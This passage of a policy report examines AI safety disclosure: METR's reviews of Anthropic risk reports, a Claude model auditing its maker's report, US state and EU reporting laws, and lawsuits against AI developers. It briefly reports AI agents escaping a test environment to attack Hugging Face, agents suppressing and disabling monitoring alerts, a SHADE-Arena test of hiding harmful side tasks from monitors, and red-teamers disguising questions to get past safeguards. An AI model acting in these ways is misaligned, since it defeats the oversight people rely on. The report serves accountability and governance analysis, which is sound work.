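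The redacted text had little effect on METR's conclusions, but METR's private correspondence with Anthropic had more. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR initially considered the public account of this work a significant weakness. In the correspondence, METR learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. After receiving this and other information about the scan, METR downgraded its complaint from significant to minor.

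METR also learned of problems with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological faults and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about SHADE-Arena, since a model that is bad at hiding its actions is safer, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

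Anthropic's report left out both facts, and no redaction showed that they were missing. METR made them public in its review. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have included each piece of information from their correspondence, so its approval of the five redactions does not cover these omissions.

### A survey answer that two reviews had to examine

METR's next review covered a section of the February 2026 Risk Report arguing that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models automating scientific research and causing a catastrophe. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this section. Yet the argument relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarized. The number of redactions would therefore have been a poor measure of how much readers could not see.

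The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three initially thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It had disclosed the original answers in its system card.

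METR had inside access when it reviewed this survey in March, but it repeated the mistaken claim that all five had changed their answers after this follow-up. While working on its later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had decided that this person was clearly answering something else. METR considered the published summary inaccurate and suggested reporting that fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

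The survey's wording was also a problem. The most reassuring answer available to employees was that the model was unlikely (below 50%) to reach the threshold. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero. Employees could see from the title that the survey concerned the company's next safety level, and a table included questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could lead people to give lower estimates.

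METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Outsiders cannot gather that kind of evidence about a model that is used only inside the company.

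In one version of its announcement, METR recommended that readers use the first of its two reviews, which covered the report as METR originally received it.

| METR's review | Period of work | Marked redactions | Effect of revisions on METR's significant issues | METR's view of the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 26 October 2025 | Several small ones, all marked in place | Fell from six to three | Agreed |
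| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Five | Two removed | Agreed, with doubts about several supporting claims |
| Automated research section of the February 2026 Risk Report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | None for METR to assess | One removed, in expectation of a correction | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate |

### Why unmarked omissions are harder to check

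A reviewer who has both the full and public versions of a report can examine every marked cut, then tell the public that the review is complete. Marked cuts also tell readers without access something about what was withheld. For example, Anthropic withheld an entire appendix from its February 2026 Risk Report, but the contents list still showed it between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of its model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model.

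When a report leaves out a fact without saying so, a reviewer has nothing to compare. The reviewer has to suspect that the fact exists, ask someone who knows it and get a full answer. Even a member of Congress can find this difficult. In August 2026 Rep. Casar's office asked whether staff at Anthropic or Irregular, an AI security firm, had noticed unusual activity, such as unexpected outgoing network traffic, in the tests where Anthropic's models reached real websites. Anthropic did not address the question in its response, so the office asked again in a second letter.

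METR's checklist makes omissions somewhat easier to catch. If a company has confirmed in writing that it shared all essential information, an employee who knows otherwise can point to a false statement. Without that confirmation, the employee would have to argue that a missing fact belonged in the report, which is debatable. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into documenting incidents and sharing the records with reviewers. A company's assurance that it found no worrying incidents is more credible if outsiders can see how thoroughly it looked.

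Neither measure helps with problems that the company has missed. The February 2026 Risk Report did not mention that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work were off for a large group of contractors, because the company had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters and the logging that would have drawn attention to the gap. METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, but even a reviewer who read the complete text would have found no mention of the problem.

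After discovering the fault, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent in the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

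In August, Anthropic judged that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. But it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that similar problems might still be undiscovered.

The August report also covered a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. thezvi was pleasantly surprised that the company disclosed so much, but his favourable view assumed that it was not silently omitting the worst of it. A long list of admitted failures is some evidence of candour, but readers cannot use it to estimate what is still missing.

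### Can a model review its maker's report?

For the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tried a check that covered omissions as well as redactions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reported that the review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, then made three criticisms.

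The review found one part of the section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model may do well on a leaked evaluation simply because it was trained on it.

The remaining criticism was about an incident that Anthropic had redacted in full. Mythos 5 rated it among the most informative about the model's alignment and argued that the company could have published a less specific account. Readers could already see that something was missing, but they learned from the review that it might change their view of the risk, which would make the redaction material. They could not confirm this without seeing the incident. METR's November review did not settle the question either, because it covered the August report's section on automated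 research.

The model's review also revealed a disagreement inside the company that the public would not otherwise have known about. According to the review, senior people had argued both for and against the higher misalignment rating. Publicly, Anthropic attributed that rating to increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web added that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

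Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and included them in the published report. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

A check like this is easy enough to run on every draft, and a model can search far more records in half an hour than METR could cover with a single employee interview. Its criticisms are also specific enough for a human reviewer to follow up. A favourable verdict is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose the model, the question and the records, and readers do not know which files the model opened or what it overlooked. If Mythos 5 were misaligned, it might have a reason to describe the assessment as sound. The model would also struggle to find a problem that nobody at the company had noticed or written down.

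### Different versions for different readers

Charnock and colleagues favoured a form of tiered disclosure, in which the public gets summaries and regulators or trusted third parties get the sensitive details. The argument for it is that the harm from revealing a fact depends on who learns it. A rival could use Anthropic's estimates of computing power to work out how Anthropic trains its models, but METR needed those estimates to judge whether Opus 4 was much more capable than its predecessor. A single public report would have had to reveal the estimates to every reader or withhold them from all.

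Private access also seems to improve the public version. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its account of training pressure and to remove or clarify weak arguments. A developer might be less willing to answer such questions if it had to publish every reply.

The main objection to outside review is that reviewers depend on the company for access. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, described Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. An external reviewer only partly reduces that reliance, because most of the non-public evidence still comes from the company. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may also be tempted to soften a criticism.

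Confidentiality agreements create another difficulty. METR signed one, so Anthropic examined the 2025 review and the next two before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the first. In March 2026 METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor, but said this did not affect any of its major conclusions. METR made no redactions in the May review.

For the March and May reviews, however, Anthropic also had the right to stop publication altogether. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, and it wants future agreements to limit the company to redacting sensitive details. Anthropic did allow METR to say publicly throughout that it was conducting a review, so people would at least have known to ask why if one had never appeared.

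Anthropic's current policy gives reviewers in a full external review more protection. They must keep intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size confidential, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The reviewing organization, the people doing the work and their superiors cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval.

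There is some evidence that criticism does not end a reviewer's access. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and published a review of part of the August report in November. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in every review so far. Nobody yet knows how the company would respond to a reviewer who thought one of its models was too dangerous to use.

Anthropic's policy favours a system in which third parties decide which developers have to make a case for the safety of their models, and whether that case is good enough. National regulation is one form this could take. Anthropic does not present voluntary review as the best long-term arrangement.

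## What do laws and reporting standards require developers to disclose?

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish some documents, send others to the state and report serious incidents. No American law yet gives an outside body the power to decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough. In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also justify each release to a regulator, which has had the power to order changes since August 2026.

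The three state laws cover models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and most of their duties apply only to the biggest developers.

### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous models, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

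Each company sets its own thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill required developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but did not prescribe any particular standards. Two companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same score on the same test, and both would comply if each had followed its own framework.

SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, meaning a model's contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Much of a modern system card, such as the pages on model welfare, falls outside this definition.

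The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework.

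California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to publish the information required in a transparency report as part of a larger document, such as a system card or model card. A company with a 200-page card only has to check that it contains every required item. But a few pages of summaries would also comply, so the law requires far less than the longest cards now provide.

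Developers have some control over when a report is due. A company's own framework describes how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. Sending a model to METR for testing or using it in-house therefore doesn't trigger a report, so Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 would not need one.

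California receives information about such models confidentially. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office in writing. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for these filings. They are exempt from public-records requests, and the law does not specify how detailed they must be, so the public cannot tell how thorough they are.

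Developers and members of the public can use the same portal to report critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, giving the date, the reason it qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend this report as it learns more. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

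Few of the failures described so far would qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

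The gap in Anthropic's biological filters would probably not count, because the company found no resulting harm and no model had caused it.

California will publish some information about the incidents it reviews. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. The law requires the information to be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may not learn which company had which incident.

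SB 53 lets developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's own policy allows broader commercial redactions, covering confidential business information as well as trade secrets.

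These rules apply only to text that a developer cuts from a document. Because the law requires summaries, a drafter can leave out an unfavorable test result without redacting anything. The main legal limit on such omissions is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggested the amendment could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states.

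The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of California's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redaction. As in California, a system card can serve as the transparency report. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a California framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" it. A framework that meets only California's minimum could therefore be too vague for New York.

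New York also gives developers much less time to report a critical safety incident. They have 72 hours from determining that one has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, while California allows 15 days. A company covered by both laws will need to investigate quickly enough to meet New York's deadline.

Large developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. They need the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Developers must also file a disclosure statement that lists their names, addresses, major owners and contacts but requires no safety findings. They must file it every two years, or sooner if those details change.

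In 2026, Illinois became the third state to adopt the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, like New York's. It requires an annual disclosure statement from 2027 and a framework from 1 January 2028. A system card can serve as the transparency report here too, but the risk summaries must be machine-readable. The law doesn't define "machine-readable", so a cautious developer may publish a data file alongside its PDF.

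The largest addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. To protect secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these versions on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking.

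The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied with the section on frameworks and disclosures, and on its internal controls. That section includes the redaction rules and the ban on misleading statements, so an auditor should check whether each redaction was necessary. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section. The law also doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe, and the procedural check that Anthropic already commissions doesn't decide this either.

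Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, who have no stated right to demand the full report. The private auditor would therefore have seen more of the evidence than the officials enforcing the law.

### Could a federal law replace the state laws?

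By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI safety rules. The main federal attempts to do so over the previous year had come from the executive branch and the Federal Trade Commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission had no power to do this.

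A House bill would threaten the state laws more directly. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act the next month. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws.

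On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which the federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator was still criticizing the three-year provision in December. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will probably make the decision.

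A federal minimum would simplify some duties more than others. A seven-day federal deadline for reporting incidents would replace California's 15-day limit but leave New York's 72-hour limit in place. If the federal law had a longer deadline than a state law but covered more kinds of incident, it would be harder to say which was more protective.

The states can also reduce duplication without an override. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, although New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal regime only if that regime also required comparable audits.

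### The EU Code and its Model Report

A Model Report gives the EU AI Office much more than California requires developers to publish. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it covers the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. The company must explain why it considers those risks acceptable, what could undermine that reasoning and how it decided to go ahead. It must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge some of the model's answers themselves.

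The report is due when the model goes on the EU market. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report then and the full one up to 15 business days later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also go through the risk-management process before significantly updating a model.

A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of a more capable version of the model, a serious incident or evidence that its tests were unreliable. It must send the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed.

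The company can redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. In return, the Code states that the AI Office will handle this information under Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects trade secrets and other confidential material (European Commission, 2025).

The Code guarantees the public much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the Code covers. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore depend on a system card that the company published voluntarily or to comply with California's law, even when European officials can see every relevant test.

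The Code sets separate deadlines for different kinds of serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as major damage to property. These categories don't match California's, so a cybersecurity breach that injured nobody might have to be reported to the EU but not to California.

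The Code also has a transparency chapter covering ordinary technical documentation. The European Commission supplies a form that marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model. Developers can use it to keep one document and give each recipient the relevant parts.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through the AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the provider. If necessary, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Providers that have not signed the Code are subject to the same powers and must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

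### Where one document can do several jobs

The table covers the main safety documents a large developer must prepare. It leaves out the ownership and contact details that New York and Illinois collect.

| Regime and document | Recipient | Deadline | Content | What the developer may withhold | Can it reuse a document? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: safety framework | Public | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use | Trade secrets and material sensitive for security, safety or legal reasons | Yes, if the framework is detailed enough for New York |
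| California and New York: transparency report | Public | By release | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments | Same as above | Yes, a system card |
| Illinois: transparency report | Public | By release | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Same as above | Yes, a system card with machine-readable summaries |
| California, New York and Illinois: internal-use summary | State agency, in confidence | Every three months, or another permitted schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No specific redaction rule | Probably, since the three laws use similar wording |
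| California: incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, any internal use | No specific redaction rule | A federal report, if the state approves the federal rule |
| New York and Illinois: incident report | State agency; also the attorney general in Illinois | 72 hours; 24 hours to an authority if danger is imminent | Similar to California's | No specific redaction rule | As in California, with extra conditions |
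| Illinois: audit report | Public and state officials | Yearly audit from 2028; published within 30 days of receipt | Compliance, deviations and internal controls | Same grounds as for the framework | No, the auditor writes a new report |
| EU Code: Model Report | AI Office, in confidence | By release, then when the risk case changes; usually every six months for top models | Full risk assessment, reasons for release, samples from tests | Only what national security law requires | Partly; a system card needs additions |
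| EU Code: serious incident report | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What happened, the harm and the response | No general redaction right | Partly; the facts overlap with state reports |

Developers can save the most work on public reports, because one system card can satisfy all three states' requirements. They can save less on confidential filings, because even when the facts are the same, staff have to decide whether an event meets each definition and when the time limit for each filing began.

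### Following one finding through the documents

With safeguards on, the hypothetical developer's red team raised the model's score from 8% to 31% by disguising the questions. In this example, the developer is large, has signed the Code, and releases the model in Europe and all three states in 2028.

The 31% figure belongs in the system card because it is a result of the company's catastrophic-risk assessment. The company could redact the number if publishing it would help attackers. Readers of its original note, "One result redacted to reduce misuse risk," would learn why the result was withheld but almost nothing about what it was. This note would be closer to what the state laws require: "We have withheld the score from a test in which our red team disguised the questions, because it could encourage attacks." Readers would then know that the result concerned a way around the safeguards.

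For Illinois, the company would put the finding in the machine-readable summary, with the same redaction. The auditor would see the 31% figure and could ask why the company had withheld it but published the reassuring 8%. If the auditor considered the redaction unnecessary and the deviation material, they would have to describe the problem in the audit report, though the public copy might still omit the number.

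The Model Report would contain the 31% figure alongside the ordinary scores with safeguards off and on. The company would describe how the red team reworded the questions and attach at least five randomly chosen exchanges. It would also have to explain why it considered the risk acceptable even though almost a third of the disguised questions had succeeded. If it published a summary, it could remove the figure and the red team's method.

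The internal-use summaries would include the finding only if the company had considered it when assessing risks from its own staff and contractors. If they used the model without safeguards, the 72.5% it scored without them would be more relevant. The company would not have to file an incident report, because the red team found the weakness in a test and nobody was harmed.

The duties would differ if the red team had made the discovery a month after release. None of the three state laws expressly requires a developer to correct a transparency report when it learns something new. The next report would be due with a new or substantially modified model, but leaving a misleading claim on the website could violate the ban on misleading statements. Under the EU Code, the company would have to update its Model Report if the finding materially undermined its case for accepting the risk.

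### Do voluntary standards save work?

The state laws require developers to summarize their results but don't specify which details readers need to understand them. STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists such details for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how they drew out its best performance. It also asks them to report the uncertainty in the scores, compare the model's performance with people's where possible and explain how the results affected their conclusion.

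If the invented developer had followed STREAM, its card would have included the spread between runs. An outsider could then have judged whether 72.5% was safely above the company's threshold or might have fallen below it on another run.

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of organizations that test AI systems), sets minimum expectations for outside evaluators' independence, their access to the model and relevant information, and their freedom to report what they find. Knowing these conditions would help readers interpret a statement that a third party had tested a model. A developer can satisfy the state laws by summarizing how far outside evaluators were involved, even if it gave them only a few days with the model or kept a veto over publication.

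Developers don't have to write another separate report for either standard. A developer can use STREAM's three-page template for the relevant part of its system card and copy much of the same material into the Model Report. Both documents can also include information about an evaluator's access and independence. Using the template for the first time would probably add work, because drafters would have to collect details previously left in test logs. Drafters should save time later if engineers record those details as they run each test.

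The legal benefit is less certain. All three states require frameworks to describe how the company incorporates industry-consensus best practices, but the laws don't require or encourage anything more specific. None of the laws mentions STREAM or AEF-1, or treats following either standard as compliance. A company's lawyers would still have to check its system card against each state's list, and its Model Report against the Code.

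## What legal risks come with publishing, and with not publishing?

A developer can deliver every required document on time and still be sued over their contents. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when agents running on its experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The suit covers OpenAI's public statements as well as the attack. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but did not follow its own internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld too much after the attack, answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

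No court has ruled on these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

### False or misleading statements

SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a weak test would therefore still have to show that relying on it was reasonable.

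Soon after SB 53 passed, the law firm ZwillGen predicted that misleading disclosures might bring civil liability under it. The statute was untested, but companies could already face liability for deceptive statements under older laws, and states have mostly used those. California's complaint against OpenAI cites public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law on its title page, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices in any industry.

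Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Attorney General alleges that the company disregarded repeated warnings from internal and external experts while "falsely assuring users it was safe". Florida also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Older laws like this one are not limited to catastrophic risk, so a state can use them to challenge a company's claim about teenagers' mental health that SB 53 would not cover.

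Selective reporting can create this kind of liability even when every number is right. Suppose the invented developer wrote in its summary that its safeguards "block more than 90% of dangerous questions". The 8% score supports the claim, but a state could argue that the summary was misleading because it left out the 31% score for disguised questions.

The developer would be legally safer writing that its safeguards are "strong". Courts generally treat vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, although SB 53 limits how vague they can be by requiring summaries of risk assessments and their results.

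### Breaking a published framework

A developer that broke a safety promise used to risk mainly its reputation. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) now lets the state penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework.

The first prominent allegation that a company had violated California's SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim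 it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards were needed only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. The company had no definitive test for this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

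The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests. But the company published its clarification with the release, too late for customers to use it to judge the plan in advance. SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to amend the framework before the release.

SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, but the law has no matching exemption for a company that fails to follow its framework, so a sincere misreading might not be a defence. To reduce that risk, a lawyer could advise the company to promise less or to leave itself more discretion.

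Anthropic (2026) lists a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and this separation may also limit the company's legal exposure. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy would not by itself violate that part of the law. A misleading claim about the voluntary policy could still lead to a case under consumer law.

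### How large are the penalties?

Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty per violation from $10 million to $1 million before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. The highest tier of duties applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty would be less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*.

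| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | No penalty appears to be public |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | None; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No fine appears to be public; the power began in August 2026 |
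| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation in a state case | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | California is seeking penalties from OpenAI |

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules on general-purpose models, ignores a request for documents or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

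The Unfair Competition Law has the smallest figure in the table, but it applies to each violation, and a court can count many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. In the OpenAI case, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties.

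### Reports as evidence against their authors

True statements can also be used against the company that published them. On 12 November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups' complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

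The plaintiffs agree with the companies' warnings, writing that the "Defendants are not wrong", and use them to argue that the companies knowingly built something dangerous. The plaintiffs would have had less to quote if the companies had said less about the danger.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, similarly used some of OpenAI's more recent disclosures as evidence of danger, although the company cites its publications to show that it is open. According to the Associated Press, he pointed out that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

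Private plaintiffs also quote companies' admissions in lawsuits against them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed over harm to a user, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The rules of evidence generally favour plaintiffs here. Section 1220 of California's Evidence Code exempts a party's own statement from the usual ban on hearsay when the other side offers it. Section 1151 gives companies some protection by barring plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence. But a published account of what went wrong is not an improvement, so it may not get the same protection.

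A company may have to hand over a safety record in a lawsuit even if it never published it. Each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and state officials can often demand them before they sue. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), an order for documents, as part of an investigation into deceptive trade practices. Tom's Hardware reported that 42 attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI that June, apparently to gather information and not yet to accuse it of wrongdoing. Publishing a finding makes a lawsuit easier to start, but once there is one, the plaintiffs may well get the underlying log even if the company published nothing.

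### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Publication can permanently destroy a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A developer that publishes its method for filtering training data in a system card cannot later stop a rival from using the published details.

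Sharing the method in confidence is much safer. Anthropic could show METR its computing estimates under a confidentiality agreement without giving up its rights in them. Protection for data filed with a government depends more on whether the law guaranteed confidentiality at the time. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a pesticide company had a protected interest only in the data it submitted while a statute guaranteed confidentiality.

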